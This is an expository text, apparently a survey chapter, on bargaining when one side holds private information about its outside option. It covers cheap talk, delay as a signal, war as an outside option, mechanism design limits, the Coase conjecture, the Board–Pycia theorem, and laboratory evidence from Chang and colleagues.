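Suppose the uninformed party believed anyone who said "my option is worth 6" and offered 6 in reply. Every weak type would then make the claim, because it would get 6 instead of 2. A strong type gets 6 in any case. When everybody makes the same claim, the uninformed party learns nothing from it, and with q = 0.4 it still does best to offer 2.

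A pattern in which some weak types make the claim and others admit the truth also fails. Suppose one message led to a better chance of an offer of 6 than another. All weak types would send the better message, so only strong types could send the worse one. The uninformed party would then always answer the worse message with an offer of 6, so it could not be the worse message. Every message in use must therefore lead to the same chance of a high offer, and the uninformed party earns 4.8 on average with or without the conversation.

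Talk fails because both types want the listener to make a higher offer. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, gives the example of a house sale. The seller cannot convince the buyer that she values the house highly just by saying so, because a seller who valued it little would say the same.

### When talk carries information

Talk can convey information if the types differ in what they want the listener to do. In Farrell and Gibbons (1989), *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, a buyer and a seller each know privately what the good is worth to them, and they talk before any serious bargaining. A party that claims to be in no hurry to trade gets a better price if bargaining follows, but the claim also makes bargaining less likely. Someone with little to gain from a trade will take that risk, while someone with a lot to gain would rather sound keen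 and accept a worse price.

Two changes to the running example show this. First, the parties divide the surplus by the previous section's splitting rule, which gives the informed party 8 if the uninformed party believes the outside option is worth 6, and 6 if it believes the option is worth 2. Second, half the time the uninformed party has another engagement worth 3, which it must give up to negotiate, and it decides after hearing the claim. If it believes the other party is weak, it always negotiates because it would keep 4, but if it believes the other party is strong, it would keep only 2, so it goes to the other engagement when it has one.

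| | Claims an option of 6 | Claims an option of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong type gets | 7 | 6 |
| Weak type gets | 5 | 6 |

A weak type that claims 6 gets 8 half the time and its option of 2 otherwise, an average of 5, while telling the truth gives it 6 for certain. A strong type that makes the same claim averages 7, because it still has 6 if it loses the negotiation. Both types therefore tell the truth. If the other engagement came up less than a third of the time, the weak type would do better by bluffing, and the claim would again be uninformative.

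Honest talk lowers the total payoff here, because with q = 0.4 the uninformed party goes elsewhere in 20 per cent of cases, and the two sides then get 9 between them instead of 10. The uninformed party earns 3.4 on average, against 3.2 without talk, while weak types lose 0.8 and strong types gain 0.2. As in every game with cheap talk, there is also an equilibrium in which the uninformed party ignores whatever it hears, so the theory shows only that talk can matter.

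Online marketplaces offer some field evidence for the trade-off. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of 100 dollars drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than other items did, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* explains that this looked odd because a seller could apparently avoid the low offers by asking 198 dollars instead of 200, yet even experienced sellers often choose the round number. Backus and his co-authors interpret the round price as a message that the seller will cut the price to sell faster. Only impatient sellers want to send that message, and such an admission of eagerness is easier to believe than a claim of strength.

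### Lies and threats in the laboratory

In experiments where people can write to each other, talk has more influence than the one-offer game allows. The most detailed numbers come from Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*. They paired 220 business students for four rounds of an ultimatum game, which is the one-offer game with money. Proposers divided 27, 47, 25 and 13 dollars in turn. If a responder refused an offer, the proposer got nothing and the responder received an outside option of 2, 3, 5 or 1 dollars, depending on the round. Some proposers knew the outside option. Others knew only that it lay between 1 and 8 dollars, and either learned the true value after every two rounds or never learned it. Some responders knew the amount to be divided and others did not. Before each offer, the responder could write anything to the proposer,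 who could send a reply with the offer.

If both sides care only about money, a proposer who knows the responder's outside option should offer slightly more than its value. A proposer who doesn't know it should offer slightly more than 8 dollars or half the total, whichever is smaller. In the 47-dollar round, these offers would be just over 3 dollars and just over 8 dollars. Actual offers in that round averaged 19.04 dollars, so most of what responders received did not depend on their options. Secrecy still helped responders, as proposers offered 41.2 per cent of the total when they knew the option, 44.4 per cent when they would learn it later and 46.6 per cent when they would never learn it.

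Responders could have used the secrecy more than they did. Of their 440 messages, 61 were deceptive. In 23 of these the responder gave a false figure, and in the other 38 the responder misled more vaguely, for instance by calling an option of 2 dollars large. The 440 include messages from pairs in which the proposer knew the option, where lying was pointless. Proposers deceived responders 60 times, 48 of them with outright lies about the amount to be divided. Proposers seldom voiced doubts about what responders told them.

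Lies hurt the liar once they were discovered, at least when the liar was a proposer. In the third round, responders who had just learned of a proposer's lie accepted 36 per cent of that proposer's offers, against roughly 80 per cent when an earlier lie had stayed hidden. The exposed liars had offered no less than the others, so Boles and colleagues read the refusals as retribution. Refusing was expensive for these responders, who earned 6.45 dollars in the round, compared with 11.05 for those who had never found out. The groups are small, 11 and 14 pairs, but the difference in earnings is large.

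*Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) used the same kind of game to test whether talk changes outcomes, again with hidden information on both sides and with lies that could be discovered and punished. Both lies about private information and threats to refuse an offer affected offers and responses, in the short and the long term. In *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), responders who threatened to refuse low offers received higher ones and were also more likely to carry out the refusal, even though such a threat is empty in the one-offer game.

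Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that anger makes such threats credible. In one version of their game, the first player can either take 5 dollars and leave the second player 15, or grab 15 and leave 5. The second player can respond to a grab by destroying everything, including its own 5. A second player who expected the grab isn't frustrated and takes the 5. One who expected 15 gets 10 dollars less than it expected, and if it is prone to anger it will give up its 5 to deprive the other of 15. A threat works by raising the second player's own expectation, which makes it more willing to carry out the threat. In their experiment with 294 participants, letting the second player write a message strongly deterred grabbing.

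Talk does not always influence the listener. In *The Value of Lies in an Ultimatum Game with Imperfect Information* (Besancenot, Dubart and Vranceanu, 2013), proposers could state how much money they had to divide, and responders could not check the statement. On average 88.5 per cent of proposers understated the amount, by about a fifth, and bigger lies went with lower offers. Responders' decisions did not depend on the statement, and the lower offers led to a net loss. The hidden fact in this game was the size of the surplus, not an outside option, and the party making the offer was the one who lied. Together, the experiments suggest that threats about one's own behaviour have some force even when they are empty in theory, and that bare statements of fact have less, though they sometimes still have some.

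### Waiting as a signal

An action can convince when words cannot, if a weak type loses more by taking it than a strong type does. Delay has this property if the informed party keeps receiving the payoff from its fallback during the talks. For example, a worker bargaining with a new employer may already have a job that will be worth 2 (the weak type) or 6 (the strong type) over the whole period if the worker keeps it. This is a disagreement payoff during the talks, so patient parties who both know its value settle on 6 for the weak type and 8 for the strong type.

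Waiting postpones only what the worker gains by moving. Let D be the fraction of that gain which survives the wait. A weak worker who settles at once gets 6. If it waits long enough to pass for strong, it gets 2 + D × (8 − 2), which is 2 + 6D. Imitation doesn't pay when

2 + 6D ≤ 6, that is, when D ≤ 2/3.

A strong worker who waits gets 6 + 2D, more than the 6 they would get by settling on the weak type's terms. They are therefore willing to wait until a third of the gain has been lost, while a weak worker is not. The employer can infer from this wait that the worker is strong, without any letter or bid.

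If each round of delay keeps 90 per cent of the gain, the strong worker has to wait four rounds. After three rounds D is 0.73, and a weak worker would still do better by imitating, with a payoff of 6.37. A fourth round lowers D to 0.66 and that payoff to 5.94, which is too little to justify imitation. The move creates a gain of 4 when the worker is strong, so a wait that brings D to exactly 2/3 destroys 1.33 of it, and the worker and the employer share that loss equally. Dividing each round into ten shorter ones would not avoid the loss, because the condition fixes how much value must be lost and therefore how much time must pass.

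This example rests on the model in Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), in which bargainers choose how long to take before answering. They found equilibria in which strong bargainers signal their strength by taking longer. For some parameter values, delay occurs in the only sequential equilibrium that satisfies an intuitive restriction on beliefs, and the delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers shrinks. According to Cramton, they solved the case in which the seller's value is known and the buyer has one of two sufficiently different values.

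With more types the waits grow longer, because each type must separate itself from the one just below it. Cramton derives a formula for a continuous range of types when the minimum time between offers is very short. The fraction of the gain left after a type's wait equals that type's gain from trade divided by the gain of the type who only just prefers to settle at once. If the worker's job could be worth anything from 2 to 6 and only the weakest type settled immediately, this ratio would be 4/8 for the strongest type, who would wait until half the gain was lost.

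Cramton also lets both sides have private information. Both hold back at first, each growing more pessimistic as the other stays silent, until the less patient one makes an offer that reveals its type. The other either accepts or waits before making a counter-offer, which the first accepts. Every worthwhile trade happens after at most two offers, but with delay. Cramton presents this as one of a continuum of equilibria.

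What delay can prove depends on two conditions. First, the side that has made an offer must be unable to improve it while waiting for an answer. Otherwise it might keep raising its offer, and how fast it learns from refusals becomes a separate problem. Second, the fallback must pay during the talks. If the 6 is a pure outside option, waiting shrinks a deal by the same proportion for both types, and a strong type has no reason to wait for a deal worth 6 when it can have 6 today. Delay is therefore good evidence that a party is comfortable in its current position or places a low value on the deal, but poor evidence that it has a rival offer it must leave the talks to collect.

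### When the other side can leave during the silence

Delay can signal private information only if the uninformed party keeps bargaining. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) examines what happens when that party can walk away. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's valuation can stop bargaining and sell on the spot market instead. Having this option can leave the seller worse off than if the spot market did not exist.

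In the worker's example, the employer might have an outside option worth 1.5, such as another candidate. This is less than the 2 it keeps from a strong worker or the 4 it keeps from a weak one. But a strong worker signals by staying silent, so the employer must wait for its 2, which is worth only 1.33 when the silence begins. An employer who took the silence as proof of strength would therefore hire the other candidate. The longest wait it would accept leaves D at 0.75, and a weak worker could gain by imitating a wait that short, since 2 + 6 × 0.75 = 6.5.

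The types then no longer separate cleanly. If all weak types settled at once, a short silence would prove strength, and weak types would stay silent too. Some of them must therefore hold out, so the uninformed party no longer gets an immediate agreement from every weak type. Wickelgren finds that this loss lowers the seller's payoff in the sale. A small option that would not help its holder if all information were public can do harm here, because the holder cannot promise not to use it.

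### War as an outside option

States that bargain over territory have an outside option, war, that destroys part of what they are bargaining over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why leaders sometimes fail to find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He found essentially two strictly rationalist answers. States may be unable to commit to a bargain, or they may have private information about their capabilities and resolve, along with an incentive to misrepresent it.

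The one-offer game fits the second answer closely. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 10 to each. B would win a war 70 per cent of the time, which gives it 7 on average before costs. A resolute B counts the cost of fighting as 1, so war is worth 6 to it. An irresolute B counts the cost as 5, so war is worth 2. A wins 30 per cent of the time and bears a cost of 3, so war is worth 0 to it. If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and believes that B is resolute with probability 0.4, it faces the same choice as the uninformed party in the one-offer game. It does best to demand 8, which only an irresolute B accepts, instead of the safe 4, so war breaks out 40 per cent of the time.

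Political scientists call this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger demand gains A more if B gives way but also makes war more likely. A would like to ask B how resolute it is, but an irresolute B gains 4 by lying, just as the weak type does. B could convince A only by doing something an irresolute state would not want to copy.

A has more reason to be careful if the hidden fact is B's military strength rather than its tolerance for costs, because B's strength also affects what A gets from war. Let fighting cost each side 3, and let a strong B win 90 per cent of the time and a weak one half the time. War is again worth 6 to a strong B and 2 to a weak one. But war against a strong B is now worth −2 to A, since A wins only 1 on average and fighting costs it 3. The large demand then earns A 8(1 − q) − 2q, which beats the safe demand only when q is below 0.4, compared with 0.5 when the hidden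 fact was B's tolerance for costs. A weak B still has reason to claim that it is strong.

The size of the risk depends on the assumed bargaining procedure. Small changes to the timing of an alternating-offers game can produce equilibria in which the uninformed state runs no such risk. This raises the question of whether some procedure would remove the problem altogether.

### Could a better procedure remove the problem?

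If only one side has a hidden option, requiring the uninformed party to pay 6 is enough to make every deal in the running example go through. When q is below 1/2, the uninformed party would refuse to be bound by this rule, although it would still work if imposed.

The problem is harder when both parties have hidden options. Let each party's option be worth 6 with probability q and 2 otherwise, independently. A deal is worth making unless both options are worth 6, because the parties would then get 12 in total by leaving and only 10 from a deal. Suppose both parties privately report their options to a mediator. If both report 2, the mediator proposes 5 each. If only one reports 6, the mediator proposes 6 for that party and 4 for the other. If both report 6, the mediator declares no deal. Either party can reject a proposal and leave.

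A weak party that tells the truth gets 5(1 − q) + 4q on average, where q is the probability that the other party is strong. If it reports 6 instead, it gets 6 from another weak party and falls back on its 2 when the other is strong, for an average of 6(1 − q) + 2q. With q = 0.4, telling the truth yields 4.6 and lying yields 4.4, so the procedure works. With q = 0.2, it fails because lying yields more, 5.2 against 4.8. No other division can make it work in that case, because two weak parties cannot average more than 5 each, and someone who reports 6 must receive at least 6, which leaves at most 4 for the other.

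Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, prove that inefficiency is unavoidable for every procedure under the following conditions:

- Both parties know the size of the surplus.
- Each party has an outside option and alone knows what it has turned out to be worth.
- Each party has a right of veto, which secures it at least its outside option in any event.
- Nobody can subsidise the parties after the fact.
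- Private information is dispersed.

The two options may be correlated in any way. Dispersion matters because a procedure can succeed when there are only two possible values, as it did at q = 0.4. Large values must also be possible, because if neither option could exceed 5, a fixed equal split would be acceptable to both sides.

The theorem gets much of its strength from allowing outside options to be correlated. Two firms bargaining in the same market may have options that rise and fall together, so one firm's report is evidence about the other's option. A designer can then make honesty worthwhile by fining a party whose report fits badly with its counterpart's. But a party with a veto can leave instead of paying. Compte and Jehiel distinguish the veto from the more familiar ex post participation constraint, which requires that no party regret taking part once everything is known. That constraint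 normally protects a party that has reported honestly. A veto also lets a party that has lied leave and take its outside option, which limits how much the designer can punish it.

The parties might also propose procedures to each other while bargaining. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2019) lets them offer menus, and menus of menus, such as "I divide and you choose". Two people share a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry, and one person's tastes are private. When offers are frequent, the equilibrium outcome is essentially unique: the uninformed party proposes its best menu among those that give every type of the other party at least what that type would get if its tastes were known. The final division can still be wasteful. The result also depends on the kind of private information. No taste is better to have than another, so the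 other side cannot punish a proposer by believing it is the worst type. Outside options do rank from worst to best, so a bargainer who makes an unexpected proposal may be taken for weak.

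## What refusals reveal, and how the right to leave changes it

An uninformed party that receives no proof and has no reason to trust what it hears can still learn from the response to an offer. If it can make another offer after a refusal, it can act on what it has learned, and the informed party will consider this before refusing. The result depends on whether the informed party can leave for its outside option between offers. In this section, only the uninformed party makes offers.

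### Why the first price drops

In most of this work, a seller names a price in each round and a buyer accepts or waits. The seller doesn't know what the good is worth to the buyer. Ronald Coase raised the problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good to many customers. That case is mathematically the same as bargaining with one buyer whose valuation is unknown.

The running example takes this form if the fallback pays during the talks, as the worker's current job did in the previous section. The job is worth 2 to a weak worker and 6 to a strong one over the whole period, so a move worth 10 creates a gain of 8 or 4. The amount the employer keeps out of the 10 corresponds to the price. With q = 0.4, an employer that could commit to one offer forever would offer 2 and earn 4.8, as in the one-offer game.

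Without that power, the low offer fails. Suppose weak workers accepted 2 at once. Anyone who refused would then be strong, and the employer would offer 6 in the next round, because keeping 4 is better than keeping nothing. A weak worker who foresees this can refuse too. If each round of delay preserves 90 per cent of the gain, waiting one round for 6 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 to the weak worker, so the employer has to offer 5.6 at the start for every weak worker to accept. Strong workers refuse 5.6 and get 6 a round later. The employer earns 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 4.08. Lower first offers earn less, because too many weak workers refuse them. If each round preserves 99 per cent of the gain, the first offer is 5.96 and the employer earns about 4.01, almost the same as the 4 it would get by offering everyone 6 at the start.

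The argument works for any number of types because buyers with higher values lose more by waiting. A buyer who values the good at v and accepts a price p gets v − p now. Waiting for a lower price p′ gives δ(v − p′). Raising v by 1 raises the first amount by 1 and the second by only δ, so if one buyer is willing to accept, every buyer with a higher value strictly prefers to. Economists call this the skimming property. After each refusal the seller can rule out the highest values, and the remaining buyers are mainly those with little to gain, which is negative selection. The seller cuts the price for them, and because higher-value buyers anticipate the cut, the first price has to drop too.

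The Coase conjecture is the limit of this process. As the time between offers shrinks, the first price falls to the lowest value any buyer might have, and trade happens almost immediately. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole (1985) and Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson (1986) proved versions of it. Chang and colleagues calculate the equilibrium prices for a buyer whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 400 and who has no outside option:

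| Discount factor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 169 | 111 | 70 | 51 | 50 | 87 |
| 0.80 | 122 | 86 | 62 | 51 | 50 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 81 | 69 | 60 | 53 | 50 | 59 |

A seller who could commit would charge 200 in every round and earn 114. Patience lowers both the first price and the profit. The number of rounds stays bounded as the rounds get shorter, so the whole negotiation takes less and less time.

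The conjecture requires a lowest value strictly above the seller's cost. If the lowest value is zero, the seller can earn anything up to roughly the profit it would make with commitment in some equilibrium, as *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) notes. Other exceptions give the seller a substitute for commitment, such as renting the good out or promising early customers a refund if the price falls. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) adds the case of a seller with many goods whose values to the buyer are independent. If each good is worth 8 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, the total value of a large bundle is very close to 6.4 per good. The seller can price the bundle slightly below that and expect almost no refusals, so a refusal reveals little. Its revenue per good approaches 6.4 if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the parties'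 patience, and 4 if the parties are patient enough relative to the number of goods.

### The right to leave

The buyer in the Coase problem can only accept or wait. Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, let the buyer also end the talks in any round and take an outside option. They proved that the game then has a unique equilibrium, in which the seller charges the monopoly price in every round. The monopoly price is the one a seller would choose if it could make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

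The running example is enough to show the proof. Suppose the 6 and the 2 are again pure outside options, both sides discount by a factor of 0.9 each round, and the number of rounds is unlimited.

The uninformed party would never offer more than 6. Suppose its largest offer were 7. Every type would accept 6.9 at once, because 7 a round later is worth only 6.3 today, so offering 7 would waste 0.1. The same reasoning rules out every offer above 6. More generally, no offer exceeds the highest outside option among the types that might still be bargaining.

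A strong type that refuses an offer and stays can get at most 6 next round, whether by accepting an offer or by leaving. This is worth 5.4 today, so it would do better to leave at once with 6. Anyone who stays after a refusal must therefore be weak, so the highest outside option among those still bargaining is 2 and the next offer will be at most 2. That is worth 1.8 today, so a weak type that refuses the current offer should also leave at once, with 2.

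The same argument holds with more types. If some types might stay after a refusal, no later offer will exceed the highest option among them. The type with that option would lose a round's discount by staying, so it would leave instead. Therefore no type stays after a refusal, whatever the offer and whatever happened in earlier rounds. The informed party either accepts each offer or leaves, as in the one-offer game, so the uninformed party makes the offer that is best in that game. With q = 0.4, it offers 2 and earns 4.8.

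In the Coase problem, a refusal lowers the seller's estimate of the buyer's value and makes a price cut attractive. When people can leave, those with the least to gain from a deal leave first, so anyone who refused an offer and stayed would have much to gain. This positive selection removes the reason to make a better offer.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium assumes that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Emiliano Catonini (2022) showed that the prediction of no price cuts and no delay holds under weaker assumptions. As Chang and colleagues report, it is enough that both parties are rational and that each keeps interpreting the other's moves as rational for as long as possible, an assumption called common strong belief in rationality.

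### How much the theorem claims

In the example with values from 50 to 400, if the buyer has an outside option worth 50, the seller charges 175 in every round. Buyers with values of at least 225 accept, and the rest leave. The seller earns 87.5 at any discount factor. Without the option, the seller earned 76 at a discount factor of 0.80 and 59 at 0.95.

The size of the option hardly matters as long as it is positive. An option worth 1 gives the seller a price of 199.5 and a profit of about 114, nearly double the profit at a discount factor of 0.95 when the buyer has no option. The seller's profit falls as the option grows beyond that, because a buyer with a better option has less to gain from the deal. When the option is worth exactly zero, both patterns are equilibria, because the buyer loses nothing by delaying departure.

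Taken literally, this means that a regulator who wants to protect buyers should keep them from having alternatives. Chang and colleagues note that this departs sharply from the usual view that alternatives protect customers, and they give that as a reason to test the theorem in the laboratory. Board and Pycia apply their result to a market where buyers search among several sellers, and it gives a foundation for the common assumption that shops post prices and do not haggle.

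Fanning (2021), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, questions the result's robustness on two grounds. First, the result relies heavily on the seller making all the offers, and many other outcomes become possible once the buyer may also make them. Second, the argument implies that a buyer who already knew its type and could take the option before the talks began would never begin them. Among the types that came, the one with the least to gain would get no more than its option, slightly later, so it would have stayed away. The same reasoning then excludes each remaining type in turn. This problem does not arise if buyers learn what the good is worth to them only after talks begin.

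Only the gain from trade matters in the theorem, so it makes no difference whether the buyer's value or the buyer's option is hidden. Fanning compares two buyers. The first is known to value the good at 1 and has a hidden option worth between 0 and 1. The second has an option known to be almost worthless and a hidden value between 0 and 1. The gains have the same distribution, and Board and Pycia's seller charges 0.5 in both cases. This equivalence also depends on one-sided offers.

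The same mechanism appears in related models without an outside seller. Fanning describes a model by Nava and Schiraldi (2019) in which a monopolist sells two varieties of a good to customers who each want only one. The seller offers one variety cheaply, possibly for nothing, and charges a high price for the other. The cheap variety serves as an outside option for customers considering the expensive one, so the seller can keep the high price. For a rental good, Jean Tirole (2016) found that the best price stays constant if customers who cancel never return. *Dynamic Monopoly Pricing With Multiple Varieties* (2021) gives the same explanation for this result, that the customers who remain are those who value the good most.

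### Two rounds, with early and late exit

The theorem depends on when the informed party can leave. A two-round version of the running example isolates the effect of this timing. The uninformed party makes an offer and, if the informed party refuses and stays, makes a second and final offer. The options are again 6 and 2, q is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the informed party can leave at any time, the earlier argument applies directly. Weak types accept a first-round offer of 2, since they would get at most 1.8 by waiting, while strong types leave and get 6. The uninformed party earns 4.8, and no other offer does better. Nobody stays after a refusal, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the uninformed party should believe about somebody who did. But a strong type can only lose by staying, so the uninformed party would sensibly conclude that this person is weak and offer 2 again.

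Now suppose the informed party can use its option only after the last round, as with a lawsuit that has a fixed trial date or a rival job that starts next month. Discounted to the first round, the options are worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The second round is the one-offer game again, so the uninformed party offers 2 if no more than half of those still bargaining are strong, and 6 otherwise.

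A first offer of 1.8 matches what a weak type can get by waiting for 2. But not all the weak types can accept it. If they did, only strong types would refuse, the second offer would be 6, and a weak type would do better by waiting for it. Enough of them must refuse to keep the second offer at 2, which requires at least as many weak types as strong among those who refuse. Strong types are 40 per cent of all cases and weak types 60 per cent, so two thirds of the weak have to refuse. (At exactly 1.8 a weak type would not mind if more of them refused, but a slightly higher offer prevents that.) A fifth of all informed parties accept, and the uninformed party earns

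0.2 × 8.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.64 + 2.88 = 4.52.

This is less than the 4.6 that the uninformed party keeps for certain by offering 5.4 in the first round. Strong types accept 5.4 because the 6 they could get by waiting would come a round later and be worth only 5.4 now. Weak types accept because they cannot get more by waiting. At a discount factor of 0.9, the uninformed party therefore gives up screening and pays everyone as if they were strong. Screening earns more once the discount factor exceeds about 0.91. At 0.95, the safe offer rises to 5.7 and earns 4.3, while a low first offer of 1.9 earns 0.2 × 8.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 4 = 4.66.

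| When the option is available | Discount factor | Best first offer | Uninformed party | Weak type | Strong type | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9 or 0.95 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Only after round 2 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Only after round 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 4.66 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.92 |

The uninformed party does best when the other side can leave at any time. With late exit and a discount factor of 0.9, every deal goes through and the weak type's payoff rises from 2 to 5.4, at the expense of the strong type, who would have liked to leave earlier. At 0.95 the uninformed party returns to the low offer, and more surplus is lost than under free exit, since strong types still leave and two thirds of the weak agree a round late. The low offer is possible here because the second round is the last, so the uninformed party can stick to an offer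 of 2 in that round. In the worker's case there was no last round, and a refusal always led to a better offer.

The two kinds of exit also differ in what the uninformed party learns. After a refusal of 1.8 under late exit, its estimate of the probability that the other side is strong rises only from 40 to 50 per cent, because so many weak types refuse too. This small change in belief still matters because the uninformed party can make another offer. Under free exit, a departure proves that the other side was strong, but it also ends the game, so the uninformed party cannot use what it has learned to revise its low offer.

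### Testing the theorem with and without an option

Chang and colleagues tested these predictions on students in Hong Kong. A seller had a good that was worth nothing to the seller and a random amount from 50 to 400 to the buyer. Only the buyer knew that amount. In each round the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused. In one treatment the buyer had no outside option. In two others the buyer could also leave and take an option worth 50 or 60, which the seller knew about. To stand in for a discount factor of 0.8, each refusal carried a 20 per cent chance that the match ended with nothing for either side. Everyone played seven matches in the same role, each with a new partner.

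The sizes 50 and 60 served as a check that nothing depended on the exact figure, and behaviour in the two groups was much the same, so the analysis combines them:

| | No option, predicted | No option, observed | Option, predicted | Option, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first price | 122 | 237 | 175 or 170 | 202 |
| Average number of rounds | more than 1 | 2.89 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Seller's average earnings | 76 | 78 | 87.5 or 82.5 | 63 |

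Sellers were predicted to earn more when their buyers had an option, but they earned less. The match between 78 and 76 in the treatment without an option is a coincidence, because sellers there asked for nearly twice the predicted price and 87 per cent of buyers refused the first offer, compared with a predicted rate of about 60 per cent.

The reversal deserves some caution. It is only narrowly significant at the usual threshold, in a one-sided test, and an earlier version of the study, Chang, Kim and Lim (2022), reported no significant difference in earnings. An outside option of 50 also reduces the gains from trade, so even a seller with full commitment would earn 87.5 with it and 114 without it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. The evidence against the predicted increase in earnings is stronger than the evidence for a decrease.

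Delay contradicts the theorem more directly. A buyer who would get less than the option by accepting the first price should leave at once, but about half of these buyers refused and stayed. So did 42 per cent of the buyers who would have done better by accepting than by leaving. Many of them were right to wait, because sellers cut their prices by more than the theorem's logic allows. With an option of 50, the second price should be at most 12.5 below the first, but a seller who opened at 200 came down by about 43, according to the line Chang and colleagues fitted to the data. A buyer with a value of 250 would get 50 by accepting 200 or by leaving, while waiting for a price of 157 was worth about 74 after discounting (0.8 × 93).

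Sellers cut their prices as if the option did not exist, and their stated beliefs fit this. After every refusal, they reported the lowest and highest values the buyer might have. With an option of 50, a buyer with a value below 62.5 should leave, because even getting the good free in the next round would be worth less than 50 today. With an option of 60, the threshold is 75. The average lowest value that sellers reported was higher with an option (82) than without one (71), as it should be. But for almost half of the sellers whose buyers had an option (29 of 59), the average of their own reported lowest values was below the relevant threshold. The highest value that sellers reported fell from round to round with or without an option, as if the buyers with the most to gain were the ones no longer bargaining. Sellers were not paid for accurate reports, so these figures are weaker evidence than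 the prices.

Some positive selection occurred, because most buyers with low values took the option in the first round. Without an option, the average value of the buyers still bargaining fell from 227 in the first round to 178 in the fourth. With an option of 50, the average fell only from 229 to 219, and with an option of 60 it rose from 213 to 261. The process then stopped because sellers did not respond to it.

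Chang and colleagues added a treatment in which sellers made a single offer and buyers had an outside option of 50. In theory, the equilibrium price is 175, the same as in the longer game. The average price was 167, statistically indistinguishable from 175, whereas sellers who could make further offers opened at 211 with the same option. Buyers accepted almost exactly when the price left them more than 50. Sellers can evidently find the monopoly price when they have only one chance, and buyers did not reject profitable deals as unfair. The departures from theory in the longer game came from the possibility of another round.

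### Why the unravelling stops

In most of the explanations Chang and colleagues consider, the theorem fails because sellers think that some buyers with little to gain might stay after a refusal. Some buyers might be optimists who expect the seller to slip and offer a low price. The seller then has reason to lower the price in case it faces one of them, and other buyers have reason to imitate them. In a model that also lets sellers make small mistakes, even a tiny share of optimists brings back delay and falling prices. Buyers who sometimes stay by mistake, when the mistake costs them little, have the same effect, and stubborn buyers who insist on a fixed price can have a similar one. Buyers may also stay in the hope that the seller will return the favour with a low price, or sellers may infer too little from buyers' behaviour, like the receivers who were not sceptical enough about silence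 in the disclosure experiments. Options that take time to arrive would also weaken the first step, although in this experiment they were available from the start. Dislike of unequal shares does not fit, because a buyer who dislikes them would still either accept or leave.

They favour the explanation that people do not carry the reasoning through enough steps. It also covers the treatment without an option, where buyers and sellers fell well short of the equilibrium too. *Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024), their companion study, was designed to find the step at which people stop. It had two rounds and three equally likely buyer values, which in one version were 70, 240 and 500. Every buyer had an option worth 50, and the seller could choose only among the prices 10, 180 and 440, each of which left one type of buyer a surplus of exactly 60.

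A buyer with a value of 70 should never wait, because even the best possible price next round, 10, would leave a gain of 60, worth 48 after the 20 per cent risk of termination, while leaving gives 50. A seller who understands this will not charge 10 in the second round, so a buyer with a value of 240 can expect a gain of at most 60 and should not wait either. Only the buyer with a value of 500 remains, so the seller would charge 440, and this buyer has no reason to wait for a price already on offer. The computer forced one match in a thousand into the second round whatever the buyer did, so that sellers could form a belief after a refusal even if no buyer ever chose to wait.

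Buyers should almost never have refused and stayed, yet they did so after 51 per cent of the 1,470 first offers. Among buyers with a value of 70, 36 per cent refused a middle or high price and stayed, although no price in the second round could have made this worthwhile. Of the 614 beliefs that sellers reported after a refusal, 37 per cent were consistent with the first step, 25 per cent with a slightly loosened version of the second and 7 per cent with the third. Even the 7 per cent overstates how well sellers reasoned, because the belief that follows from all three steps is usually one third for each type, which is also what someone who had learned nothing would report. Only 13 of the 147 sellers ever paired that belief with the best price for it.

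After a refusal, sellers most often reported equal chances of the low and middle types and no chance of the high type. This belief was badly wrong in the experiment, though it would be reasonable in a market where buyers could not leave. High-type buyers, who had a value of 500, refused a price of 440 in 82 per cent of cases, and they were the largest group left after a refusal of the highest price, at 44 per cent. Two thirds of second-round prices were the best given the seller's stated belief, so mistaken beliefs caused most of the problem. In the version with a middle value of 240, sellers earned 88 on average, against a predicted 147.

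## Outside options that arrive without the other side seeing

The theorem that a buyer's right to leave keeps the seller from cutting its price assumes that the buyer has an outside option from the first round. Often the option arrives later, if at all. For example, a worker may negotiate with one employer while still looking for another. Hwang and Li (2013), in *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option*, changed only this assumption and found that the seller could no longer hold its price.

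In their model, a seller names a price in each round for a good that it does not value itself. In the numbers used here, the buyer values the good at 10 or at 6, and only the buyer knows which. After each refusal, an outside option worth 2 arrives with probability λ (lambda). Once it has arrived it stays, and the buyer can take it in that round or any later one. A buyer who ignores every offer and leaves at the first chance gets, on average,

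W = 2λ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)).

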